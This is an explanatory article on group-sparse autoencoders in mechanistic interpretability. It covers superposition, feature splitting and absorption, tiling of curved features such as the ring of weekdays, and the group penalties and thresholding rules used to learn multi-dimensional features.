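# Group-sparse autoencoders and the search for multi-dimensional features in neural networks

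## What a group-sparse autoencoder is

A group-sparse autoencoder is a model that rewrites the vector of numbers a neural network produces at one layer as a sum of a few parts. Each part lies in a small linear subspace (a line, a plane, or a space of a few more dimensions), and the directions that span a subspace switch on and off together. Researchers use the method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs by studying its internals. Most work in the field uses a simpler model, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose parts are single directions. Researchers turned to groups because some of what networks represent appears to need more than one direction.

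### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many vision models read an image as a grid of small patches. For each token or patch, every layer of the network computes a vector of numbers called the activation. In Meta's language model Llama-3.1 8B, this vector has 4,096 entries. Studying the entries one at a time is rarely informative, because a single entry often responds to several unrelated things.

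*Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) describes two hypotheses that underlie the search for better units. One is the linear representation hypothesis, under which a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call such a direction a feature. According to *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, the early hope was that each direction would stand for one concept and that the distance along it would measure how strongly, or how surely, the concept was present.

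The superposition hypothesis explains how a network could hold more features than it has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent each concept with its own direction, which overlaps slightly with the others. The overlaps cause little interference as long as only a few features are present at once, but they make it impossible to read the features directly off the raw vector. SAEs are an attempt to separate the features again.

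### The standard sparse autoencoder

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the basic version, which consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation, z is the code and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The encoder matrix E and the offsets b and c turn the activation into a long list of scores, and the ReLU function sets every negative score to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent. Each latent has a decoder direction, which is its column of the matrix D, and adds that direction to the reconstruction in proportion to the latent's value.

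The code is much longer than the activation. An SAE for one layer of Llama-3.1 8B with 32 latents per dimension has about 131,000 latents and, by Ghilardi and colleagues' count, roughly 1.07 billion parameters. The largest one that Gao and colleagues trained, on activations from GPT-4, had 16 million latents. A code that long could reconstruct any activation in countless uninformative ways, so training adds a charge for activity to the reconstruction error:

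loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖z‖₁ is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all latents, and λ sets its weight. Minimising the loss leaves most latents at zero on any given input. The L1 penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active, because any reduction in their size lowers the penalty. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a Top-k rule, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly.

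Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a researcher (or, more often now, another language model) looks at the inputs that activate a latent and tries to name what they have in common.

### Feature splitting and absorption

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still divide them up in unhelpful ways. In feature splitting, one feature is spread over several latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of a mathematics latent that is replaced in a larger SAE by separate latents for algebra and geometry. They also found a real case in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, where one latent responds to tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another to those that begin with an uppercase "L". They don't think this kind of splitting is necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to find and some uses may need the finer distinction.

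In absorption, which is harder to notice, a general latent fails to fire because a more specific latent has taken over its content. In another SAE for the same model, one latent seemed to detect tokens that start with "S", yet it stayed at zero on the token "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction contained a component of the "starts with S" direction. That component was only about a fifth of its size in the main latent, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, which made up the difference. After the researchers removed the component, switching off the "short" latent no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

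Chanin and colleagues trace absorption to the pressure for sparsity. Because the word "short" always starts with "S", one latent can carry both directions where two would otherwise activate, which lowers the loss. They reproduced the effect with four orthogonal artificial features in a 50-dimensional space and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that one feature occurred only when another was present. The latent for the dependent feature now carried both directions, and the latent for the more general feature did not activate when the dependent feature was present. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and varying the size or sparsity of the SAE did not remove it.

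### From directions to groups

All four features in that experiment were single directions, which is the case an SAE ought to handle best. Group-sparse autoencoders address a further difficulty, which is that some features may not be single directions. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, give the example of a tree, which can be a sapling or a redwood, green or bare, a birch or a willow, and still be a tree. A multi-dimensional feature is one that a network represents with several coordinates that do not separate into independent one-dimensional features. Researchers have devised statistical tests for this condition.

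The days of the week are a standard example. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) plotted activations from layer 8 of Mistral-7B, an open language model, and found the days arranged in a ring. Moving an activation around the ring changed the probabilities that the model assigned to the names of days, so the ring has some effect on the model's output. An ordinary SAE has no single unit for a ring, so it can only cover the ring with several latents, each pointing at part of it. Dalili and Mahdavi count this as feature splitting too, although it has a different cause from the split between algebra and geometry.

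A group-sparse autoencoder changes the unit. It cuts the code into G groups of latents, usually of equal size, and builds the reconstruction from the groups:

x̂ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + D_G z_G + b

Each z_g is a short vector containing the coefficients of group g, and each D_g holds the decoder directions that span the group's subspace. On any one input, only a few of the z_g are nonzero. The coefficients in an active group can vary freely, and in most versions they can be negative. Whether a group is active depends on its group norm, ‖z_g‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. If each group has only one latent and negative values aren't allowed, the model is an ordinary SAE.

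Suppose, as an idealisation, that the seven days sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and that one group of two latents spans the plane of the circle. The group's coefficients would then be these:

| Token | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Group norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | 1 |
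| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | 1 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | 1 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 1 |
| a word unrelated to days | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

The group norm is the same for every day and zero for the unrelated word, so it shows whether the feature is present. The two coordinates together identify the day. Neighbouring days have similar coordinates, and Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. An SAE with one latent per day could distinguish the days equally well, but its code would not show that Monday and Tuesday are neighbours, or that both are days. A researcher would have to compare decoder directions to find that out.

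*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives the general reason for treating the two kinds of information differently. Working out which factors are present in an activation is a selection problem, so sparsity is the right assumption. But sparsity should not be assumed when working out where the activation lies within a factor, which is a geometry problem. For example, Tuesday is not a worse answer than Monday just because it needs two nonzero coordinates and Monday needs one.

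The individual coordinates of a group have no fixed meaning, because we can rotate the two decoder directions within their plane and adjust the coordinates to match without changing the reconstruction or the group norm. Fel and colleagues therefore treat the subspace as the basic unit, rather than any particular set of axes in it. Interpreting a group requires looking at how inputs are spread over the whole subspace, which is more work than reading a list of the inputs that most activate one latent.

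The subspace can have more dimensions than the shape it contains. A circle is a one-dimensional curve but needs a plane to hold it, and a curve that bends in more directions could need many more dimensions. For a circle, the group supplies only the plane. It could still produce points at the centre of the circle, where no day lies, so researchers can see the circle only by plotting the coordinates of real inputs. The definition also does not ensure that training will group the right latents together.

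### Where the idea comes from

Group sparsity is older than the study of language models. In 2000, Hyvärinen and Hoyer used a version of independent subspace analysis to learn features from natural images, with each feature a subspace. Fel and colleagues cite it as a forerunner because it reproduced a property of complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to a striped pattern regardless of exactly where the stripes fall. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, introduced the group lasso for regressions where several variables encode one factor and should enter or leave the model together. Its penalty is the sum of all group norms, and it can set whole groups to zero, as the L1 penalty does with single coefficients. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Group Sparse CNNs for Question Classification with Answer Sets*, built "group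 sparse autoencoders" to help classify questions, and believed theirs to be the first fully neural model with group-sparse constraints. They also trained one on images of handwritten digits, with 500 hidden units in ten groups, and found that one group had learned forms of the digit 0 and another forms of 7. Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues (2021), in *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders*, replaced ReLU with a "Group ReLU" that shrinks a whole group or sets it to zero, depending on its norm. They proved that training converges close to the true dictionary under certain assumptions. Interpretability researchers returned to the idea in 2025 and 2026. The two fullest treatments, both from June 2026, are Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), which they tested on language models, and the block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) of Fel and colleagues, who worked on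 vision and image-generation models and call groups "blocks".

### Other methods with a similar name

In the Group-SAE of Ghilardi and colleagues, the groups consist of layers. Neighbouring layers of a language model produce similar activations, so one SAE can be used for several of them. Sharing SAEs this way cut training compute by up to half on three small Pythia models, with slightly worse reconstruction. Each latent is still a single direction that switches on and off independently of the others.

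Methods that group inputs are easier to confuse with the ones above because they use the same mathematics. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, studied models such as CLIP, which map images and captions into one shared space. Ordinary SAEs trained on such a space tend to learn latents that fire only for images or only for text. Kaushik and colleagues counter this by penalising the sum of √(z_i² + w_i²) over all latents i, where z and w are the codes of an image and its caption. This has the form of a group lasso penalty, but each group consists of one latent on two inputs, whereas SASA and the BSFs group several latents on one input. The penalty therefore encourages an image and its caption to share active latents, but does not encourage different latents to span a subspace together.

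In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) apply a similar idea to the patches of an image. They cluster the patches into regions and encourage each latent to cover a whole region. At layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, this raised the average overlap between a latent's patches and a coherent region from 0.516 to 0.594. Similar grouping appeared earlier in image restoration. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) describes a method that forces similar patches to share one set of nonzero coefficients, and in *Group-based Sparse Representation for Image Restoration* (2014), "group" means a stack of matching patches.

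## Why single directions break up a multi-dimensional feature

Two directions at right angles span a plane, so an SAE could in principle reconstruct the ring of weekdays with two latents, or with three if latents cannot be negative. Trained SAEs tend to use many more. Dalili and Mahdavi give two mathematical reasons for this. One is geometric and applies when too few latents may fire at once. The other comes from the L1 penalty and applies even when enough latents may fire.

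### Covering a feature with a few directions at a time

Suppose a feature occupies a d-dimensional subspace, and at most k latents may be active for it on any one input. Its values at a fixed distance t from the origin lie on a circle if d is 2 and on a sphere if d is 3. Dalili and Mahdavi define the k-sparse covering number as the smallest number of unit directions such that each of these values lies within a distance ε of the span of at most k of those directions. (The span of a set of directions is all sums of their multiples.) If the covering number is larger than k, different values of the feature have to use different sets of directions, and Dalili and Mahdavi say that the feature splits.

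The circle with k = 1 is easy to work out. A single direction reconstructs the points on its own line exactly, and the error for any other point is t times the sine of the angle between that point and the line. An error of 10% of the radius corresponds to an angle of 5.74°, so one direction covers an arc of 11.48°. If its coefficient can also be negative, it covers a second arc of the same size on the opposite side. Dividing the circle into these arcs gives the number of directions needed:

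| Permitted error, as a share of the radius | Directions, coefficients of either sign | Directions, no negative coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 32 |
| 5% | 32 | 63 |
| 1% | 158 | 315 |

With k = 2, two directions reconstruct every point exactly if their coefficients can be positive or negative. If coefficients can't be negative, exact reconstruction takes three directions, spaced 120° apart, with two active at a time.

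For a feature of d dimensions, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that whenever k is smaller than d,

N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C depends on d, on k and on how much of the sphere the feature covers, but not on ε. The proof compares areas. The points on the sphere that lie within ε of the span of k directions form a band, and the band's share of the surface is at most a constant times (ε/t)^(d − k). From N directions one can form at most kN^k sets of k or fewer. The bands of all these sets must together cover the feature, so N^k has to be at least a constant times (t/ε)^(d − k). Taking the k-th root gives the bound.

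The exponent falls quickly as k rises. For a four-dimensional feature, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by eight if one direction may fire, by two if two may, and by about 1.26 if three may. At k = 4 the bound disappears. Four directions at right angles span the whole subspace, so greater accuracy needs no more directions.

The theorem assumes that the feature takes every value in at least a small patch of the sphere. Seven isolated points don't meet this condition, and seven directions reconstruct them exactly even with k = 1. A curve that winds through many dimensions doesn't meet it either, because it leaves most of the sphere empty. With k = 1, the number of directions needed to cover a smooth curve grows only in proportion to t/ε, however many dimensions the curve bends through. The very fast growth therefore applies to features that vary freely in all their dimensions,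 and not to the usual examples (days, months, years), which are points along a curve.

Noise and other active features loosen the bound further. Dalili and Mahdavi account for both by replacing ε with ε + η + μst, where η is an upper limit on the noise, s is the number of active features and μ is the largest overlap between the subspaces of two features. With 20 active features and an overlap of 0.05, the μst term equals t and the bound gives no information.

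They also tested the effect of the number of active latents on artificial data. Each activation was the sum of four features out of 256, and the features had between 1 and 16 dimensions. They trained Top-k SAEs with 4,096 latents and counted the latents that supplied 90% of each feature's reconstruction. With 64 active latents per input, a four-dimensional feature took about 8 latents and a 16-dimensional one about 32. That is two latents per dimension, as one would expect if every axis needs one latent for positive values and another for negative values. When they cut the number of active latents to 32, the four-dimensional features still took 8, but the 16-dimensional ones broke up across 647 because too few latents could be active at once to represent them. The SAE also explained only 47% of the variance within the 16-dimensional subspaces, down from 93%.

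Dalili and Mahdavi argue that splitting also raises the amount of data an SAE needs, because every direction must receive some examples. They show that if N directions fire one at a time, it takes at least (N − 1) · log(N(1 − δ)/δ) samples to see each of them at least once with probability 1 − δ. For the 16 directions of the circle and δ = 0.05, that is 86 samples. Their guarantee for estimating the plane itself uses roughly 600,000 samples at the same accuracy, if activations have 4,096 entries. The 86 is a minimum, whereas 600,000 is known to be enough but may not be necessary. Even so, any reduction in data from estimating the whole feature would have to come from features with many more dimensions than a circle, for which N grows very large.

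### How the L1 penalty favours extra directions

A ring needs only two or three active latents at a time, and SAEs often allow 64 or more per token. Many features share that limit, but it is unlikely to explain every case in which an SAE splits a ring. The L1 penalty favors using more directions even when the limit leaves enough latents for a basis.

A point at distance t from the origin, midway between two orthogonal decoder directions, has coordinates t/√2 and t/√2, so the two latents add up to √2 · t, or about 1.41t. If the dictionary also contains a direction along the diagonal, one latent with value t reconstructs the same point. Both codes are exact, but the penalty is about 29% lower for the diagonal one. The extra direction adds nothing to what the SAE can reconstruct, because it lies in the plane that the first two span.

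An SAE with an L1 penalty trades reconstruction error against the penalty, so for each value of the feature, Dalili and Mahdavi take the code that minimises the usual L1 loss, with the squared error halved. If the decoder directions form an orthonormal basis of the feature's subspace, each coordinate can be treated separately. The best code shrinks every coordinate towards zero by λ, or sets it to zero if it was smaller than λ. When all d coordinates are larger than λ, the reconstruction falls short by λ in each, so the residual has length λ√d and points along a diagonal.

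We now add a unit direction whose coordinates in the basis are c₁, …, c_d. Giving this direction a small coefficient reduces the reconstruction term at a rate equal to the direction's inner product with the residual, and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. For inputs whose coordinates have the same signs as c, the inner product is λ(|c₁| + … + |c_d|). Unless the direction lies along one of the axes, |c₁| + … + |c_d| is larger than 1, so the inner product exceeds λ and adding the direction lowers the loss on these inputs. Its coefficient can stay at zero on all other inputs, so the average loss also falls. The argument holds for any λ below t/√d.

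For example, with a radius of 1 and λ = 0.1, the basis code for the point at 45° has two latents of 0.607 and leaves a residual of 0.1 in each coordinate, for a total loss of 0.131. If the diagonal direction is available, the best code has one latent of 0.9 and a loss of 0.095.

Each new direction takes up a latent, and an SAE has a fixed number of them. Dalili and Mahdavi answer this objection by considering a dictionary that contains the basis plus spare copies of its vectors. Rotating one copy towards the diagonal by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the average loss, so this dictionary is not even a local minimum, and training can reduce the loss by moving away from it.

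These results have limits, which Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge. The proof chooses the best possible code for each input separately, whereas a real SAE computes its codes with one fixed encoder that may not find them. The average loss in the proof is therefore a lower bound on the loss of any SAE with the same decoder, and reducing that bound doesn't guarantee that the trained loss will fall. The proof also treats one feature in isolation, with values spread evenly over a sphere. Most importantly, it covers only the L1 penalty. A Top-k rule doesn't penalize the size of a latent, so two latents of 0.71 incur no more penalty than two of any other size. If Top-k training splits a feature, it must be because the number of active latents is limited, and a latent that can represent part of a ring alone leaves a place free for some other feature.

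The decoders of two published SAEs contain some of the redundancy expected from this argument. Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE and a Mistral-7B SAE and measured how many dimensions each cluster needed for 80% of its variance. The median cluster had 2.18 directions per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral-7B. With an 80% threshold, a cluster of unrelated directions would score about 1.25, so the redundancy beyond that is modest. Clustering alone also can't show that the L1 penalty caused it.

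### Tiling in trained SAEs

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how SAEs handle curved features, which it calls manifolds (smooth shapes such as curves or surfaces). The paper defines an SAE as capturing a manifold if one small, fixed set of latents reconstructs every point on it, and the set has no more latents than the manifold's subspace has dimensions.

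Bhalla and colleagues prove that good reconstruction implies capture if the dictionary already contains k directions that span the subspace, an idealised procedure computes the codes, and no two directions in the dictionary overlap by more than 1/(2k − 1). For a plane, this limit is 1/3. In a dictionary that covers the circle with 32 directions, neighbours are 11.25° apart and overlap by 0.98, far above the limit. The theorem therefore applies to an SAE that has avoided splitting from the start, and Dalili and Mahdavi's L1 result gives reason to doubt that training produces such an SAE.

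The alternative to capture is tiling, in which each latent responds to a limited stretch of the manifold and several latents together indicate the position along it. Neuroscientists know the same arrangement from place cells in the hippocampus, each of which fires in one part of an animal's surroundings. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling:

- In shattering, distant parts of the manifold activate almost entirely different latents. For the weekdays, this would mean one latent for Monday, another for Tuesday, and so on, with hardly any overlap.
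- In dilution, many latents fire at each point and their ranges overlap heavily, but no small set of them accounts for the whole shape.

SAEs with 512 latents and a Top-k rule produced both shattering and dilution on artificial data made from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. With very few active latents, the manifolds shattered. Capture was best at around four active latents, and dilution occurred above that. The covering bound explains the shattering, because too few latents could fire. It doesn't explain dilution, where more than enough latents can fire to form a basis but the SAE still doesn't learn one.

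They also found dilution in a real language model. They trained SAEs of five designs (standard L1, Top-k, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama-3.1 8B. For most designs, the sparsity settings allowed 64, 128 or 256 active latents per token. The researchers then fed the model template sentences in which a single quantity varied, such as a temperature, an age, a year or the hex code of a colour. For each quantity they added latents one at a time, always taking the one that explained most of the remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions of the shape. This greedy search can miss the smallest sufficient set, so it may overstate the number of latents needed, though the gap they describe is wide.

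Individual latents had localised responses. The years form a helix, and most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, firing once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade, but neither kind identifies a year by itself. For the weekdays, individual latents responded selectively to single days.

Tiling also occurred outside the L1 design, so the L1 proof cannot fully explain it. The covering bound does not obviously explain it either, because 64 to 256 latents could fire and shapes such as the ring of weekdays need only a few. Competition between features for a limited number of active latents may explain the rest, but neither paper proves that it does.

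Tiling causes practical problems if it is as common as these results suggest. Bhalla and colleagues propose that it explains several known complaints about SAEs. Someone who inspects one latent sees only a fragment of the concept and may invent a meaning for it. Someone who increases one latent to change the model's output pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. And two SAEs trained on the same data can tile a curve in different places, so their latents don't match even though both describe the same shape.

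### The geometry that each design assumes

Tiling also differs between SAEs. Fel and colleagues explain this by citing *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), by Hindupur, Lubana, Fel and Ba, which describes a duality between an SAE's design and the geometry of the concepts it can recover. On this view, an SAE is a hypothesis about how activations arise, and the form of its encoder and decoder determines what shapes of concept it can recover.

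Bhalla and colleagues showed the differences for the weekdays by sampling points in the three-dimensional space around the ring and colouring each by its most active latent. The L1 SAE divided the space along flat boundaries, while the Top-k SAE divided it into sectors by angle. The difference comes from their encoders. In the L1 SAE, each latent switches on when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, which happens on one side of a flat boundary. In the Top-k SAE, a latent switches on only if its score is among the k highest. Doubling the length of an activation doubles all the scores (ignoring the offsets) and doesn't change their ranking, so the ranking depends only on the angle.

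Both designs build the reconstruction by adding multiples of directions. Another family treats concepts as points, called landmarks, which are stored in the decoder. The coefficients are non-negative and sum to 1, so every reconstruction is a weighted average of landmarks. This seems well suited to curves, since landmarks can sit along the curve.

The point-based design fails when several features are present at once. Suppose an activation is the sum of a day and a month. The landmarks must lie near such sums, so each one represents a combination, such as Monday in March. Covering every combination takes 7 × 12 = 84 landmarks, whereas 7 + 12 = 19 directions would be enough. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if the two features lie in orthogonal subspaces and the second is never zero, no landmark can come close to the first feature's own curve. No subset of the landmarks isolates the days,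 because every landmark includes a month. SpaDE, the only point-based SAE they trained on Llama, explained about 62% of the variance, while the direction-based designs explained 84% or more.

Adding directions separates different features, but nothing in the design groups the directions that belong to the same feature. Group-sparse autoencoders are meant to provide this grouping.

### The case for leaving the SAE as it is

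If an SAE tiles a ring but reconstructs its activations accurately, the position on the ring must still be recoverable from the code, as Bhalla and colleagues stress. They compared SAEs of different designs and found that individual decoder directions matched poorly, but that the codes matched well when they looked only at inputs from one manifold. The SAEs captured the same shape with different latents, so one could keep the ordinary SAE and work out after training which latents belong together.

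The obvious way to do that is to group latents whose decoder directions are similar. But two directions that span a plane can be at right angles, and latents for opposite sides of a ring may point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues look at activity instead. They record each latent as s = +1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and fit a model from physics known as the Ising model:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

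The terms h_i account for how often each latent fires in general. The couplings J_ij measure how strongly two latents tend to fire together, or exclude each other, given the activity of all the others. Latents that jointly capture a manifold should have positive couplings. In a shattered manifold the couplings should be negative, because a latent for Monday is rarely active on the same token as a latent for Tuesday. Strong couplings of either sign are therefore a clue that two latents belong to the same feature.

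On the Llama SAEs, they compared five measures of similarity using three latents each for days, colours and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, separated the three sets most clearly. Neither the similarity of decoder directions nor the correlation between activation strengths separated them. This was an easy test because the nine latents were chosen in advance. The method also worked without labels on a BatchTopK SAE, where it found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracked measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

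Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call regrouping unreliable, "a workaround, not a solution". Many latents respond to more than one feature, which makes the statistics used to group them less clear, and the groups can be no better than the way the original latents tile the features. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, report that they tried several regrouping methods on SAEs for vision models "without great success". In their artificial data, regrouping recovered much of the geometry when features occurred independently, but less when features tended to occur together. They also found that group-sparse models sometimes split a single manifold between two groups, so learning the groups during training reduces splitting but does not eliminate it.

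## The group penalty and the rules that select groups

An autoencoder that learns its own groups needs a loss that counts active groups instead of active latents. The simplest version adds a fixed charge λ for each active group to the reconstruction error:

½‖x − (D₁z₁ + … + D_G z_G)‖² + λ · (number of groups with z_g ≠ 0)

Researchers call the second term the L2,0 penalty. The 2 refers to the Euclidean norm of the coefficients in each group, and the 0 refers to counting how many of those norms are above zero. Each active group adds λ to the penalty, regardless of how large its coefficients are or how many of them are nonzero.

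If the penalty counts latents instead, a feature that fills a plane adds twice as much to it as a feature along a line, because the plane needs two latents. Fel and colleagues see this as a cause of tiling, since one latent that fits only a stretch of a curve adds half as much as two that span the curve's plane. They offer this as an interpretation of earlier results and don't prove that training leads to tiling.

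### Deriving the penalty from a prior

Fel and colleagues derive the L2,0 penalty from assumptions about how activations arise. They assume that the decoder directions are fixed and that those within a group are orthonormal (of length 1 and at right angles). An activation is the sum of the active groups' contributions, plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every entry. Each group is on with probability p, independently of the others. When a group is on, its m coefficients are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius R. This is called a spike-and-slab prior, where the spike is the probability 1 − p that a group's coefficients are all exactly zero and the slab is the flat distribution over the ball.

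The aim is to find the most probable code z for a given activation x. By Bayes' rule, the probability of z is proportional to the prior probability of z times the probability of x given z. Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a sum with three kinds of term:

- The noise contributes ‖x − Σ D_g z_g‖² / 2σ².
- Each inactive group contributes −log(1 − p).
- Each active group contributes −log(p/V), where V is the volume of the ball.

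Switching a group on therefore adds log((1 − p)V/p) to the sum. Multiplying everything by σ² gives the loss above, with

λ = σ² · log((1 − p)V/p)

Because the prior is flat, the penalty doesn't depend on where the coefficients lie in the ball. Sparsity therefore applies only to the choice of groups.

For example, let the noise have a standard deviation of 1, let each group be active on 1% of inputs, and let R be 10. For a group of two latents, V is about 314 and λ is about 10.3. If the group's subspace is at right angles to all the others, switching the group on lowers the reconstruction term by half the group's squared norm, so the group is worth using only if its norm exceeds 4.5. For a group of three latents, the threshold is 5.1. Fel and colleagues point out that larger groups have to reduce the error by more before they are worth switching on.

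That is true when the ball is large, but not in general. If R is 1, the volume falls from 3.14 in two dimensions to 0.24 in sixteen, and the penalty falls with it. The derivation also compares the probability of being exactly zero with a probability density, whose value depends on the units of measurement, so it supports the form of the penalty better than it supports this formula for λ. In practice, researchers usually set the number of active groups directly.

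The assumption of a flat slab matters less. According to Fel and colleagues, a Gaussian slab gives the same count of active groups plus a penalty on their squared norms, and a density that falls off exponentially with the group norm gives the group lasso penalty. If the spike at zero remains, so does the penalty per active group. The independence assumption is harder to defend for language, where the word "short" always comes with the feature "starts with S". Because the decoder directions are fixed, the result concerns how to code an activation with existing groups, not how to learn the groups.

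### Why exact selection is impractical

Minimising the ideal loss requires finding the best set of groups for each activation. One of Dalili and Mahdavi's SASA models has 4,096 groups, of which 20 are active on each token, and there are roughly 7 × 10⁵³ ways to choose those 20. If all the subspaces were at right angles, each group could be scored separately, and the best set would be the 20 groups with the highest scores. But if a dictionary has more directions than the activation has entries, some directions must overlap, and the value of one group then depends on which others are active. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

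Greedy methods add one group at a time, always taking the one that best matches what the previous groups left unexplained. Dalili and Mahdavi cite a theorem that such a method finds exactly the right groups if the dictionary is known, each group is orthonormal, the inputs have no noise, and fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) groups are active, where μ is the largest overlap between two subspaces. If μ is 0.05, up to ten groups can be active.

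Autoencoders use faster approximations because they must choose groups in a single encoder pass. Some replace the count with a penalty that is easier to minimise, and others fix the number of active groups in advance. Dalili and Mahdavi have no proof that their encoder picks the right groups when several features are present, and leave this question to later work.

### The group lasso

The group lasso charges for the size of each group instead of its presence:

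λ(‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + … + ‖z_G‖)

The L2,1 penalty is the sum of the group norms. For one group with coefficients (3, 4), the L1 penalty is 3 + 4 = 7, while the group norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

*Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks* (Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues, 2016) applies the penalty to a network's weights. Each group contains all the connections leaving one neuron, so training can remove whole neurons. The penalty multiplies each group's norm by the square root of the group's size so that groups of different sizes count equally. This factor makes no difference when all groups are the same size, as in most group-sparse autoencoders.

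The gradient of the norm of a group's coefficient vector z_g is z_g/‖z_g‖, which has length 1 and points in the same direction as z_g. For (3, 4) it is (0.6, 0.8). A step against this gradient shortens the vector without changing its direction, and the step is the same size for weak and strong groups. The gradient of the L1 penalty at (3, 4) is (1, 1), so a step against it shrinks both coordinates by the same amount, which changes the vector's direction.

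The norm has no gradient at zero, but any vector of length 1 or less is a subgradient there. A group therefore stays at zero if the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to its coefficients has length at most λ. Plain gradient descent still rarely reaches exact zeros. With steps of length 0.01, a group with norm 0.004 jumps past zero to a norm of 0.006 on the other side. Scardapane and colleagues therefore had to set the smallest weights to zero at the end.

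In an autoencoder, the encoder computes a new code for every input, so it has to produce the zeros itself. It can do so with the group soft-threshold. If u is the vector of encoder scores for a group,

z = max(1 − θ/‖u‖, 0) · u

A group with a norm below the threshold θ becomes zero, and any other group loses θ from its norm. This rule exactly solves a small version of the problem, finding the z that minimises ½‖u − z‖² + θ‖z‖, where u is the group's vector before thresholding. Among vectors of a given length r, the closest to u points in the same direction as u. That leaves ½(‖u‖ − r)² + θr to minimise over r, and the minimum is at r = ‖u‖ − θ, or at zero if that is negative.

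With a threshold of 1, the scores (3, 4) become (2.4, 3.2), so the norm falls from 5 to 4 and the direction stays the same. Thresholding each coordinate separately gives (2, 3) instead, which turns the vector by about 3°. The distortion is worse near the axes, where the smaller coordinate is below 1 and becomes zero. On a ring of radius 5, about a quarter of the ring is within 11.5° of an axis, and points there end up on that axis and would lose most of the information about where on the ring they were.

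The group norm also removes the L1 penalty's incentive to add extra directions. It depends only on a point's distance from the origin, so adding a diagonal direction does not lower the penalty. Scardapane and colleagues obtained their best results with the sparse group lasso, a mixture of the two penalties that also sets individual weights to zero within the remaining groups. If this mixture were applied to activations, its L1 part would again make the penalty lower along particular axes.

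Like the L1 penalty, the group lasso shrinks the groups that stay active. With a threshold of 1, a group of norm 5 shrinks by 20% and a group of norm 2 by half. A trained encoder can compensate by producing larger scores, but it cannot correct the shrinkage for all norms at once. If it multiplies its scores by 1.2, a group of norm 5 comes out at 5, but a group of norm 2 comes out at 1.4 and one of norm 10 at 11.

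The group lasso's main mathematical advantage is convexity. With a fixed dictionary, any local minimum is also a global minimum. Training an autoencoder also changes the dictionary, which makes the combined problem non-convex, so this guarantee does not apply to the trained model.

### Two earlier group autoencoders

The "Group ReLU" of Theodosis and colleagues is the group soft-threshold. The name is slightly misleading because, with one latent per group, the function shrinks positive and negative values alike, while an ordinary ReLU sets all negative values to zero. Their encoder and decoder shared weights, and their training loss was the reconstruction error alone, so sparsity came entirely from the threshold.

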